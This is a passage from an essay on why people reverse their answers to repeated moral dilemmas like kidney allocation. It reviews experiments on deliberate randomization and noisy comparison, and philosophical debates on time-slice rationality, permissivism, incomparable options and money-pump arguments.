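When repetitions are far apart and unannounced, people might vary their answers because their mood has changed their priorities, because they compared the options imprecisely, or because they want to randomize. To isolate the wish to randomize, Agranov and Ortoleva repeated questions in a row and told people they were doing so. A mood is unlikely to change within a few seconds. Someone who compares lotteries imprecisely can repeat her first answer without comparing them again, because she knows the next question is the same. But someone who wants to randomize still has a reason to vary her answers.

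This argument depends on people's priorities staying fixed between consecutive answers, and Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't rule out priorities that fluctuate even then. It also depends on people not making a fresh comparison each time, an assumption that response times give some support. When a hard question was repeated in a row, the median student took 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the next two, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. When the repetitions were far apart, the second and third answers still took 7 and 6 seconds.

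Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, reply that people may speed up because they have already read the lotteries. A student could skip the reading and still compare the lotteries again, as the drift diffusion model allows. But a new comparison should take longer on a hard question than on a choice between 98 and 103 tokens, and students' second and third answers showed no significant difference in speed between the two kinds of question. The software recorded times only in whole seconds, so it could have missed a very quick comparison. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also suspect that people who are told about the repetitions may infer that the researchers expect varied answers.

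Even if the students randomized when they knew about the repetitions, they may not have when they didn't know. This matters for the kidney studies, which disguised their repeated cases. Agranov and Ortoleva found that students who varied their answers to a question in one condition were more likely to vary them in the other. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment with 49 students and found similar overall rates of varying (84% when the repetitions were far apart and 65% when they were in a row). But on the hard questions, they found no significant link between varying in one condition and varying in the other.

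Adamo and Coricelli also tracked the students' mouse movements, since a curved path suggests that a person feels drawn to both options. In the announced repetitions, the paths were curved on the first choice and much straighter on the next two, as if the students were carrying out a plan. In the unannounced repetitions, the paths stayed equally curved. Adamo and Coricelli interpret this as deliberate balancing across the choices, but it would also fit students who decided afresh each time.

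### Hedging between moral theories

A coin flip can be better than either option it decides between. Suppose the woman takes two moral theories seriously. Theory 1 favors the patient who has waited longer, so A scores 10 and B scores 0. Theory 2 favors the patient who would gain more years of life, so B scores 10 and A scores 0.

| Who gets the kidney | Score on theory 1 | Score on theory 2 | Worst score |
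|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin flip (expected scores) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If she judges each option by its worst score, the coin flip is best. More generally, if A gets the kidney with probability *p*, the expected scores are 10*p* on theory 1 and 10(1 − *p*) on theory 2. The lower of the two is greatest when *p* is ½.

When she is unsure which theory is right, she has a reason to toss a coin only if she especially wants to avoid doing badly by either theory. If she simply averaged the two theories' scores with equal weight, A, B and the coin flip would all score 5. If she gave theory 1 a weight of 60%, A would score 6, the coin flip 5 and B 4, so she should pick A every time.

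*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2012) models this kind of caution in choices between lotteries. The person has several ways of valuing money and is unsure which to use. Under each valuation, she works out the sure sum that would be as good as the lottery, and she judges the lottery by the smallest of these sums. She then picks the mixture of the available lotteries that does best by that standard. The model predicts that people who randomize will tend to overvalue sure things. Agranov and Ortoleva found such a link, but it was weak (a correlation of 0.22 for announced repetitions).

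Guaranteed sums of money put the different valuations on one scale, but moral theories have no obvious common scale, and the best mixture depends on how their scores compare. If B's score on theory 2 were 20 instead of 10, the woman would have to give A the kidney two-thirds of the time to balance the theories.

Hedging would also produce a pattern that randomly shifting priorities cannot. Suppose a third patient, C, scores 4 on both theories. With all three available, tossing a coin between A and B gives an expected score of 5 on each theory, so the woman ignores C and picks A half the time. If B drops out, any chance of picking A lowers her expected score on theory 2 below 4, so she always picks C, and A's chance falls from 50% to zero. Priorities that shifted from day to day couldn't cause this drop, because on any day when A was the best of the three, A would also be better than C. The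 kidney studies compared only two patients at a time, so they could not test for this pattern.

With a single kidney, hedging with a coin toss balances only the expected scores. After the coin lands, one patient has the kidney, and that result scores 0 under one of the theories. Someone who cares about the outcome rather than the chances beforehand gains nothing from the toss.

### The case for weak preferences

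Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people randomize when they have an obvious way to do it, and they call the results from announced repetitions convincing evidence of this. But they attribute ordinary inconsistency, where people aren't told that a question will be repeated, to imprecise comparison rather than randomizing. They think people compare options imprecisely when *strength of preference* is weak, meaning that the options are close in value.

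Agranov and Ortoleva had considered this explanation and concluded that gaps in value could not account for their results. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute that conclusion to the lotteries used. The average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens on hard questions and by at least 15 on easy ones. "Hard" and "easy" therefore meant almost the same as "small gap" and "large gap", so once an analysis included these labels, the size of the gap could explain little more.

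Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, including many with medium-sized gaps, four times each without announcing the repetitions. The students varied more on pairs with smaller gaps. Afterward, the researchers let the students choose a mixture for each pair by deciding how many of four balls in an urn should stand for each lottery. A student who had picked the first lottery three times out of four could ask for that same mixture. The students asked for a mixture of both lotteries in 945 cases, but only 15% of these mixtures matched their earlier choices.

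An exact match is a demanding standard, since a person choosing between two answers at random with equal odds would split four answers evenly only 37.5% of the time. Still, if the students had been randomizing independently in the proportions they later asked for, about 40% of the cases should have matched. They should also have given the same answer all four times in about 25% of cases, but they did so in 61%. So in most cases, students who wanted a mixture when offered one had not produced one on their own.

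In another experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 221 people directly about unannounced repetitions. About 90% had noticed them, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who had noticed but hadn't tried to be consistent, 10 mentioned hedging or something like it, and 12 said they had changed their minds. When people could choose a coin flip, they did so 12% of the time if it was free and about 4% of the time if it cost something.

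On a simple strength-of-preference account, noise should often change people's choice between 98 and 103 tokens because the gap is small, yet only four of the Zurich students ever varied their choice. Hedging explains this easily, because no sensible way of valuing money favors 98 tokens. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that their account can also explain it if the noise affects people's priorities instead of the final comparison.

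Both sides could be partly right, since a coin flip is also more attractive when the choice is close. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues halved all the payouts, which shrinks the gaps between them, the share of coin flips rose from 4.7% to 5.5%. Both noise and deliberate randomization could therefore explain why reversals in the kidney studies tend to cluster in close calls.

### Fairness and responsibility

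People have other reasons to randomize when their choice affects someone else. Flipping a coin gives two claimants the same chance, and the person choosing doesn't have to prefer one of them.

*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which people could take €7.50 for themselves, take €5 and give another person €5, or toss a coin to decide. About a third tossed the coin, compared with 6% when both options affected only the person choosing. In a field experiment, donors gave 20% more when they could flip a coin to decide between two charities.

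Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) theorize that people regret a bad outcome less if they left the choice to chance, because they feel less responsible for it. They gave people the same choice twice and paid them for one answer picked at random, and 28% answered differently the second time. When offered a free coin flip, 53% took it. The researchers also studied applications to German universities, where students submitted several rankings at once and only one would count. Of these students, 14% submitted rankings that contradicted one another, even though they had no strategic reason to.

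*Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* lists situations in which people prefer to hand a decision to someone or something else. These include choosing between very similar options, choosing between undesirable ones, making a choice they might regret or be blamed for, and choosing for other people. A contested kidney case can fit several of these.

### Would people toss a coin over a patient's life?

Many people who would toss a coin over money refuse to do so when a life is at stake. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) described two kidney patients to 152 Dutch students. One patient was younger, and the other had a better chance of a successful transplant. Of the students who judged the arguments for each patient, 53% considered them equally strong, but only 26% of those who had to decide what to do chose to toss a coin. When the choice was between a play and a concert, 42% of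 those judging the arguments found them equal, and 52% of those deciding chose the coin.

Much of the resistance was to the coin itself. In another life-and-death case, where a man and a woman both needed the only intensive care unit, 30% of students chose to "toss a coin", 67% chose to "use a random device" and 78% chose to give both an equal chance. In the kidney case, the average acceptability of a coin toss rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 if the doctor was related to one of the patients, presumably because the toss prevented favoritism. A participant in a kidney survey who likes equal chances but finds coins callous might privately vary her answers instead, though these experiments don't show that anyone does.

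The results on money may overstate how often people hedge in kidney surveys for two other reasons. The students stood to gain from choosing a mixture they liked, whereas answers about an imaginary kidney don't affect any patient. Agranov and Ortoleva also report early evidence that the people who like randomizing over gains dislike it over losses. The woman can see her choice as saving one patient or as condemning the other, so it is unclear whether the finding about gains or the one about losses applies to her.

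In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) used kidney cases to test directly whether people want to randomize, though they didn't repeat the cases. They gave 62 people 15 pairs of patients and let them answer "flip a coin", which they did 30% of the time. Another 60 people saw the same pairs but had to pick a patient. If people who want a coin flip choose at random when they can't have one, the second group should have picked the less popular patient in about 23% of its answers, but it did so in only 17%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted a coin flip picked the less popular patient about 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

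McElfresh and colleagues then had other people judge 40 pairs each and looked for a rule that predicted when a person would flip the coin. No single rule worked for everyone. Of the 106 people who flipped the coin at least once, 29 best fit the rule of flipping when the patients' scores were close, and 22 best fit the rule of flipping when both patients had high scores.

They also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. Someone who wants both patients to have the same chance, but has to choose, would pick the lighter drinker on Monday and again on Thursday. A researcher who saw only these consistent answers would never learn that she wanted the patients to have equal chances.

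## When is it irrational to answer differently?

If the woman was judging who ought to get the kidney, at least one of her two answers may be false. If she was choosing between two patients with equally good claims, neither answer can be false, and anyone who calls her irrational must give a different reason.

### Judgments that cannot both be true

If the woman judged on Monday that only A ought to get the kidney and on Thursday that only B ought to, she was wrong at least once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that, unless she can tell when, she should trust neither judgment. They compare her to two people who disagree although both know the same facts and reason equally well. Many philosophers think that neither person should be confident in such a case, and the woman can't even suspect that her other answer came from someone less competent. She could dismiss one answer if she had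 given it in circumstances that distort judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also see no problem if she changed her mind for a reason.

They are partly concerned about philosophical method. Philosophers test moral theories against judgments about particular cases and revise both until they fit together, a procedure called *reflective equilibrium*. No theory can fit the woman's verdict on this case if the verdict keeps changing.

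The rate of reversals sets a minimum on how many of a person's judgments are false. Every conflicting pair contains at least one false judgment, so if 20% of a person's pairs conflict, at least 10% of the judgments are false. The true share could be much higher, since a person can also be consistently wrong. But someone with an error rate of 10% would still be right most of the time. Reversals give the most reason for distrust when a person's answers to a case split evenly. If the woman had judged in A's favor nine times out of ten, the one different answer would look like a mistake.

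A false judgment can still be rational, though. A doctor can study an ambiguous scan carefully and still misread it. The woman also never believed both things at once, so she was irrational only if one of her judgments was unreasonable in itself or if rationality requires people to agree with their earlier judgments.

### Does rationality require agreement with one's past self?

*Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), by the philosopher Brian Hedden, describes a physicist called Frank who adopts four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day, with no new evidence in between. Frank seems irrational, but four physicists who each hold one of those interpretations do not. One might conclude that people should be consistent with their past selves in a way they needn't be with each other.

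Hedden thinks this is a mistake. He defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that what a person ought to believe at a given moment depends only on her state of mind at that moment. On this view, she is no more bound by her earlier beliefs than by those of someone else with the same evidence. Sarah Moss has defended a similar position.

One of Hedden's arguments uses an imaginary teletransporter that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden points out that we can work out what each copy ought to believe without settling that question, because the answer depends on the evidence each one has now. A rule that tied people's beliefs to those of their past selves would make the answer depend on whether each copy is the same person as the original.

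This does not excuse Frank, because Hedden also accepts *uniqueness*, the thesis that a given body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief. If Frank's evidence stayed the same all day, he was irrational for most of the day. Likewise, if two physicists had identical evidence but different views, at least one of them would be irrational.

If the woman's evidence was the same on both days, then at least one of her judgments was irrational by this standard. That judgment was irrational because it fit the evidence poorly, and her inconsistency is only a sign of this. If the considerations were evenly balanced, both judgments were irrational, since she should have had no firm view. Hedden is describing ideal rationality, so falling short of it is no disgrace. He also counts memories and background knowledge as evidence, so her evidence could have changed between Monday and Thursday even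 though the survey listed the same facts. Applying his view to the kidney case also assumes that facts about two patients can support a moral verdict in the way that data support a physical theory.

Hedden is more lenient about preferences. He says rationality doesn't settle whether to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, so there must be rules about how preferences fit together, such as a ban on circular preferences. Under time-slice rationality, those rules apply only to the preferences a person has at one time. A woman who merely prefers on Monday to give the kidney to A, and on Thursday to give it to B, breaks none of them.

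Critics reply that some rules of rationality must apply over more than a single moment. Podgorski argues in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that such rules govern mental processes like reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments don't count against them. If the woman started to compare the waiting times, lost track and blurted out an answer, her mistake would be in her reasoning, which took longer than an instant. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a different rule, that people should fill in the details of plans they have only partly made. Someone who decides on Monday to give A the kidney should go on to arrange the operation instead of starting over every morning.

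Someone can reverse an answer in a survey without breaking either of these rules. The woman can reason properly from start to finish on both days, and answering on Monday doesn't give her a plan to complete.

### Can the same facts support both answers?

Philosophers who reject uniqueness, called *permissivists*, hold that two people can have exactly the same evidence and reach different conclusions without either being irrational. A divided jury is the usual example. Hedden replies that jurors who hear the same testimony still bring different memories and background knowledge to it.

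Under most versions of permissivism, the woman's reversal is still hard to defend. Podgorski's *Dynamic Permissivism* sorts these versions by how they explain rational disagreement. According to one, the evidence can support both conclusions at once, and a person may adopt either. That would excuse her reversal, but few permissivists accept this version, because evidence for a claim seems to count equally against the claim's opposite. According to a more popular version, evidence supports a conclusion only relative to a person's starting assumptions or standards. People with different standards can then rationally disagree, but the woman could rationally give two answers only if her standards changed between Monday and Thursday. A further version, *conservatism*, treats already believing something as a reason to keep believing it. That makes her reversal harder to defend if she still held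 Monday's view when she sat down on Thursday.

In 2005 the philosopher Roger White objected that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. As Podgorski reconstructs the argument, it would apply to the woman as follows. Suppose she knows the facts permit her to judge in favor of either patient. Then, as far as the truth is concerned, she might as well have tossed a coin. But nobody can rationally keep believing something they regard as the result of a coin toss. So she can't rationally hold either judgment, which contradicts the supposition that the facts permit both.

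A permissivist can reply that her judgment isn't arbitrary by her own standards. Podgorski finds this unsatisfying. He imagines that when you were young, a scientist tossed a coin to decide which of two sets of standards you would grow up with, knowing that they would lead you to opposite opinions. On learning this, you should presumably lose some confidence in your opinion, however well it fits your standards.

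His own version of permissivism is about how people should think a question over. They should draw only the conclusions supported by the evidence they consider at the time. How much evidence they should consider depends on how much time they have and what is at stake. A man who hears evidence on the radio against his paper's thesis should normally reconsider the thesis, but not while his apartment is on fire. A woman who believes that Joe was at a party has no reason to reexamine that belief until a murder trial depends on whether he was there.

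On this view, both of the woman's judgments may be rational even if the evidence as a whole supports only one verdict about the kidney. If she focused on A's long wait when she answered on Monday and on B's 20 years when she answered on Thursday, each judgment followed from what she had considered. The view also weakens White's objection, because learning that someone reached a different conclusion after less thought is no reason to doubt your own.

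Podgorski concedes, however, that the worry returns if the other person thought about the question at least as carefully. Here the other person is the woman herself, who may well have spent the same 20 seconds on the patients both times. When she learns that her answers conflict, she should reconsider or become less confident. Hedden's theory supports the same conclusion, since it treats Monday's judgment like that of an equally informed colleague. She is therefore most clearly irrational if she learns of the reversal and remains just as sure of her latest answer.

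### Conflicting duties that remain in force

The argument so far depends on the assumption that "A ought to get the kidney" rules out "B ought to get the kidney". Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus denied that such claims always rule each other out.

Williams argued in 1965 that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. Noticing that two of one's beliefs conflict tends to weaken at least one of them. But a person who acts on one of two conflicting desires may still have the other, and regret what she missed. Duties can persist in the same way, so a doctor who rightly gives the kidney to A may still have failed B.

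Marcus argued in 1980 that principles can be consistent even if they sometimes conflict. She imagined a game in which two players each turn over a card, black beats red, and high beats low. If one player turns over a red ace and the other a black two, the rules give opposite results. But the rules are consistent in the sense that players could get through a whole game without turning over such a pair. For the same reason, a person who accepts both "help those who have waited longest" and "help those who would gain most" has not contradicted herself just because the two principles conflict in a particular case.

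If they are right, each of the woman's answers could be partly true. A and B both have a claim on the kidney, and she mentioned one claim on each day. Williams recognized that this defense is limited, because a person with conflicting duties still has to decide what to do. The question "What ought I to do, all things considered?" calls for one answer, and kidney surveys pose a similar question. So the defense shows that she was right to feel torn on both days, but not that both of her final verdicts were correct.

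Peter Winch, also writing in 1965, went further, arguing that two people could judge the same case differently and both be right. In Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, a sailor strikes and accidentally kills a superior who has falsely accused him of mutiny. Captain Vere considers the sailor innocent before God but condemns him to death, as military law requires. Winch wrote that he would have weighed the same considerations as Vere and found it morally impossible to condemn the sailor, yet he did not think Vere had acted wrongly.

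This probably doesn't cover one person answering on two different days. For Winch, deciding such a case partly means finding out what you can and can't do. If the woman concluded on Monday that she couldn't turn A away, and then calmly did so on Thursday, her Monday conclusion was probably wrong. Winch's argument would clear her of irrationality only if she had changed in the meantime, or if her Monday and Thursday selves count as two people, as they do for the purposes of Hedden's theory.

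### When neither patient has the stronger claim

Now suppose that the woman was only choosing and that neither patient has the stronger claim, so her two answers don't contradict each other.

The simplest way this can happen is an exact tie, in which case she should be indifferent. Philosophers use the *small-improvement argument* to show that many hard choices are not ties. Patient A+ is the same as patient A, except that the transplant would add 11 years of life instead of 10, so A+ has a stronger claim than A. If A and B were exactly tied, A+ would also have a stronger claim than B. Yet someone who can't decide between A and B will often find it just as hard to decide between A+ and B. If she is right that the second choice is just as hard, A and B were not tied.

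The argument works for preferences too. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley compares two examples. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills each will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if someone adds a dollar to the egg.

Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not exactly equal in value. Options could be incomparable for a person who is committed to rough priorities but not to exact ones. Suppose the woman considers two sets of weights equally reasonable. One gives 0.10 to each year of life gained and 0.30 to each year of waiting, and the other gives 0.14 and 0.20. Both give 0.60 to a dependent.

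| Patient | Score if waiting counts for more | Score if years gained count for more |
|---|---|---|
| A (10 years gained) | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| A+ (11 years gained) | 3.20 | 3.14 |
| B (20 years gained) | 2.90 | 3.40 |

A+ beats A in both columns, but B beats both of them in one column and loses to both in the other. *Decision making under indeterminacy*, by the philosopher Robert Williams, develops a model of this general kind, in which a person's state of mind has several precise versions, none of which is the correct one. The model supports responding differently to the same choice at different times, so the woman might act on the first column on Monday and on the second on Thursday.

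Joseph Raz, who discussed such cases in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), thought that reasons often rule out the bad options but leave several eligible ones, and the person simply picks one. On his view, the woman needs no further reason for picking A on Monday or B on Thursday.

Ruth Chang thinks that many such options can be compared. Besides being better, worse or equal, she says, one option can be *on a par* with another. B clearly has a stronger claim than a version of A who would gain only a month of life. That gain can be lengthened one month at a time until it reaches ten years. Chang argues that one more month can't turn two patients who can be compared into two who can't. She concludes that A and B can be compared, even though neither has the stronger claim and the claims are not equal. Critics suspect that this argument is flawed, because similar reasoning would show that adding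 grains of sand one at a time never produces a heap.

The difference between Raz and Chang could affect whether a reversal needs explaining. Chang believes that someone facing options on a par can commit herself to one of them, and that the commitment gives her a new reason to favor it. The woman would need some explanation for choosing B on Thursday if she had committed herself on Monday to standing by patients with dependents, but not if she had merely picked A.

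One objection to both accounts is that she may just be bad at telling which claim is stronger. With her original weights, an extra year adds 0.1 to A's score, which under the Bradley–Terry model would raise her chance of picking A over B only from 50% to about 52%. She could easily fail to notice so small an improvement even if the patients had been exactly tied. The small-improvement argument therefore requires her considered view that the extra year doesn't settle the matter, not just her hesitation.

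### Could someone take advantage of her?

Economists and philosophers often call a pattern of preferences irrational if a person who has it will knowingly accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Chang suggested in 1997 how this could happen with incomparable options. Suppose a hospital has set the kidney aside for A, who would gain 11 years. On Monday a colleague proposes giving it to B instead, and the woman agrees because A's claim isn't stronger. On Thursday another colleague proposes going back to A. The delay has cut A's gain to 10 years, but B's claim still isn't stronger, so she agrees again. The two swaps return the kidney to A, who now gains one year less.

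Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses cases like this to argue that rational preferences must be *complete*, meaning that for any two options, a person must prefer one or be indifferent. He argues that the first swap was the mistake, because it gave up something better than what she ended with. The second swap can't have been the mistake, because A+ was no longer available by then. Her earlier decision to turn it down was a sunk cost, and her choice between B and A should depend only on those two options. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will in fact do later, so the first swap was irrational even if she would have kept the kidney for B on Thursday.

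A cautious person could avoid the trap by refusing the first swap. But Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers catches cautious people as well. Suppose the woman knows in advance that she will face these four steps:

| Step | She can take this and stop | Or she can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gains 10 years | go on to step 2 |
| 2 | A gains 9 years | go on to step 3 |
| 3 | B gains 20 years | go on to step 4 |
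| 4 | A gains 11 years | take 19 years for B |

She reasons backward from the end. At step 4 she might choose 19 years for B, which is worse than 20 years for B, and nothing at step 4 is better than 20 years for B. So at step 3 she would stop, with 20 years for B. At step 2 she would therefore be choosing, in effect, between 9 years for A and 20 years for B. She can't rank those, so she might take the 9 years. Going on at step 1 could therefore leave A with 9 years instead of 10, and it would not lead to anything she ranks above 10 years for A. So she stops at step 1 and takes the 10 years, although she could have secured 11 by going on to the end.

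Completeness requires less of her than it may seem to. Gustafsson compares a person with complete preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store every possible sum but can work out any sum when asked. Completeness also allows indifference, and an indifferent person may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday. Gustafsson objects to her being unable to rank the patients even after A's gain has improved by a year. Her reversal alone doesn't show that she is unable to rank them then.

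Thornley, who was asking whether advanced AI systems would need complete preferences, replies that a person can defeat all such schemes with a simple policy of never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. In the hospital example, the woman may swap A+ for B on Monday, but on Thursday she refuses to go back to A, because A with 10 years is worse than the A+ she gave up. The policy never makes her act against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer A to B. It also protects her in the four-step series. If she goes on from step 1, she will no longer accept 9 years for A at step 2, and if she turns down 20 years for B at step 3, she will not take 19 at step 4. She ends up with 11 years for A or 20 for B.

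Gustafsson's premises imply that this policy gives weight to a sunk cost, so the dispute is about whether an option that is no longer available can matter to a present choice. It seems reasonable that it can, at least for someone who can't rank the remaining options. She gives up nothing she prefers by following the policy, and if she doesn't follow it, a patient may lose a year of life.

She might instead say that her Monday decision gave her a reason to stick with B. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, rejects that idea. If deciding to do something created a reason to do it, people could justify a bad action merely by deciding on it. He argues that intentions create requirements of consistency instead. As long as the woman intends B to have the kidney, for example, she must intend whatever she believes is necessary for that. The requirement concerns how her attitudes fit together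 and does not make B's claim any stronger. His position is hard to reconcile with Chang's view that commitments can create reasons. The consistency requirement also doesn't obviously forbid her to drop the intention on Thursday.

Other writers recommend a bias toward the status quo. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that people who face incommensurate options can reasonably stick with it. The woman would then refuse the first swap and leave the kidney with A+. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, had already argued that a person with incomplete preferences can rationally make choices that don't fit any single ranking. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain several supposed errors, including attachment to the status quo, concern for sunk costs and coherent arbitrariness.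 Someone who repeats an arbitrary earlier choice may be protecting herself from a loss.

Hedden answers arguments of this kind differently. The version he discusses involves people who change their beliefs in ways that lead them to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose. He compares a person's earlier and later selves to the suspects in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but when both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This can happen without either of them being irrational. In the same way, two doctors on different shifts could shorten a patient's life by a year by making two reasonable swaps. But the woman has less of an excuse than the doctors, who may never meet, because she can write down on Monday what she gave up and read the note on Thursday.

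None of this makes the survey answers irrational. The woman gained nothing on Monday that she could trade away on Thursday, and the patients were imaginary, so none of them lost a year of life. The argument matters when her answers have lasting effects, and even then it shows only that particular sequences of choices are irrational. If she picked A for one kidney and B for another in two separate but identical cases, nobody would be worse off than under some alternative she prefers.

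### Would she be embarrassed?

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that behavior is irrational for a person if she is embarrassed by it once it has been explained to her. The explanation may include an analysis of her choices but no new facts about the options. If she would happily do the same again, calling her irrational is unlikely to change what she does.

The test gives different results depending on why the woman changed her answer. If she had misread 20 years as 10 on Monday, she would be embarrassed and correct her answer. If she had meant to give both patients a chance, she would not be embarrassed, though she might wish the survey had let her toss a coin. If she had changed her mind after finding a better argument, she would reject Monday's answer but stand by the change. If the patients' claims seemed incomparable to her, she could say without embarrassment that she had to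 name someone.

The most doubtful case is when she weighed everything carefully both times and was sure both times. She might accept that the choice was close and still be embarrassed at how certain she had felt. Under the test, her confidence would then count as irrational but her choices would not, in line with what Podgorski's and Hedden's theories imply for judgments.

Many people seem to regard reversals as failures. In the study by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, most participants who noticed the repeated questions said they had tried to be consistent. But people can try to be consistent without being ashamed of inconsistency, and some participants may only have wanted to look sensible to the researchers.

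One weakness of the embarrassment test is that its result depends on a person's temperament and on how someone explains the behavior to her. A shameless person would pass whatever she did. The same pair of answers could be described as "You contradicted yourself about who should live" or as "You found two patients almost equally deserving and picked a different one each time", and the first description will embarrass more people. The test works best when people hear a neutral explanation and get a private chance to revise their answers, which some experiments on repeated choices have given them. The result may also depend on the stakes. A woman who is untroubled by her answers about imaginary patients could still be dismayed to learn that she had allocated a real kidney in the same way.

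## Can the explanations be told apart?

Whether the woman was irrational depends largely on why she gave the kidney to A on Monday and to B on Thursday. Researchers can't observe the reason directly, but they can look at what else she does. The table shows what to expect under each explanation and separates careless mistakes from imprecise ones.

| Explanation | Later answers | Response time | Told that the case is a repeat | Offered "undecided" | Shown both answers |
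|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless mistake | Keep varying | Fast, even on easy cases | Repeats her answer, if she is paying attention | Has no special reason to use it | Corrects one |
| Imprecise comparison | Keep varying on close calls | Slow on close calls | Repeats her answer | Uses it on close calls | Compares again and picks one |
| Unformed preference | Keep varying until she forms one | Fast or slow, depending on how she decides | Repeats her answer | Uses it often | May accept either |
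| Careful deliberation | Keep varying on close calls | Slow | Repeats her answer, unless she thinks of something new | Uses it when the reasons balance | Defends both or reconsiders |
| Deliberate randomization | Keep varying | Fast once she has decided to randomize | Still varies | Uses it if it means a coin toss | Keeps both |
| Lasting change of mind | Stay with the new answer | Slow when she changes her mind | Repeats the new answer | Rarely uses it | Keeps the newer one |

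Most of these expectations depend on further assumptions. A careless person may answer just as thoughtlessly when told that a question is a repeat, and someone who wants to look sensible may change an answer she meant.

If the woman stays with B from Thursday on, she has probably changed her mind for good. If she keeps varying her answers when she knows the case is the same, she is probably doing it on purpose. Unformed preferences and careful deliberation are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because either way she weighs the patients afresh each time.

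### What more repetitions can show

Suppose people answer a dilemma twice and 14% reverse their answer, as with the sacrificial dilemmas. Everyone might lean toward one side and pick it 92.4% of the time, since 2 × 0.924 × 0.076 is about 0.14. Or, as in an earlier example, 72% of people might never change their answer while 28% choose at random. Researchers can distinguish these populations with ten answers per person, but not with two.

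| | Everyone picks their usual answer 92.4% of the time | 72% never waver, 28% toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse between two answers | 14% | 14% |
| Give the same answer all ten times | 45% | 72% |
| Depart from their usual answer at least three times in ten | 3% | 25% |
| Reverse again next time, among those who have just reversed | 50% | 50% |

Real participants seem to fall between these extremes. On the contested cases in Study Two by Boerstler and colleagues, response stability had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, less than such a mixture would produce. But if everyone had been equally consistent, chance alone would have produced about 8 to 11 points, depending on how many sessions people completed.

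The figure in the last row of the table is the same for both populations because each answer is an independent draw. Lasting changes of mind would lower this figure, which may partly explain why it was only about a third in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study.

With ten answers, researchers can sometimes recognize a lasting change in a single person. Suppose the woman picks A five times and then B five times. If she had given those ten answers in random order, the chance of only one switch would be 2 in 252, or less than 1%. With three answers, she could easily produce A, B, B by chance.

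Political scientists and sociologists have built statistical models to look for lasting changes across whole populations. In *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability*, Hill (2001) adds a third group to Converse's two, people who rationally change their opinions, which makes it possible to estimate the size of all three. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) compare a model in which people fluctuate around a fixed position with one in which their changes last.

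But none of these methods reveals why someone fluctuates.

### Sorting 404 people into four groups

Keswani and colleagues tried to tell the explanations apart by combining response stability, averaged over the six repeated kidney cases, with model stability. They split the 404 participants into four groups, using the median of each measure.

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | People | Model entropy over the sessions | Keswani and colleagues' reading |
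|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Starts low and falls | They rely more and more on the feature that matters most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Starts higher and falls | The same |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | High, with little change | They keep weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Highest, and stays high | They treat each case separately or answer partly at random |

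The sizes of the groups are not evidence that there are four kinds of people. Splitting both measures at their medians will produce four groups from any spread of scores, and the strong correlation between the measures (0.65) can explain the groups' sizes. If both measures followed bell curves with that correlation, about 296 people would be stable on both or unstable on both, and the actual number was 300. Two participants with almost identical scores can also end up in different groups if a median falls between them.

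Part of the correlation comes from the method. Each session's model used all 60 answers, including the 12 to repeated cases, so a person who reversed on those cases was also likely to get a different model. In addition, the formula for overall model stability adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so a person whose models agree at 0.6 each time would score 2.4 after five sessions but only 1.2 after three. Taken literally, the formula would make people who dropped out early look less stable, and only 132 of the 404 participants completed all five sessions.

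Keswani and colleagues also tracked how much the importance of each feature changed, using *model shift*, a running total of the squared changes between sessions. It rose steeply among the 153 people who were unstable in both respects (a correlation of 0.74), and the researchers concluded that these people were substantially revising their priorities. But a running total of squares can't fall. If years of life gained accounted for 50% of a woman's decisions in one session, 30% in the next, then 50% and 30% again, her total would keep rising even though she was only going back and forth. The distance between her first and last models would be a better sign of lasting change.

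Random answers would produce everything that set these 153 people apart: frequent reversals, models that disagree, high model entropy and a large model shift.

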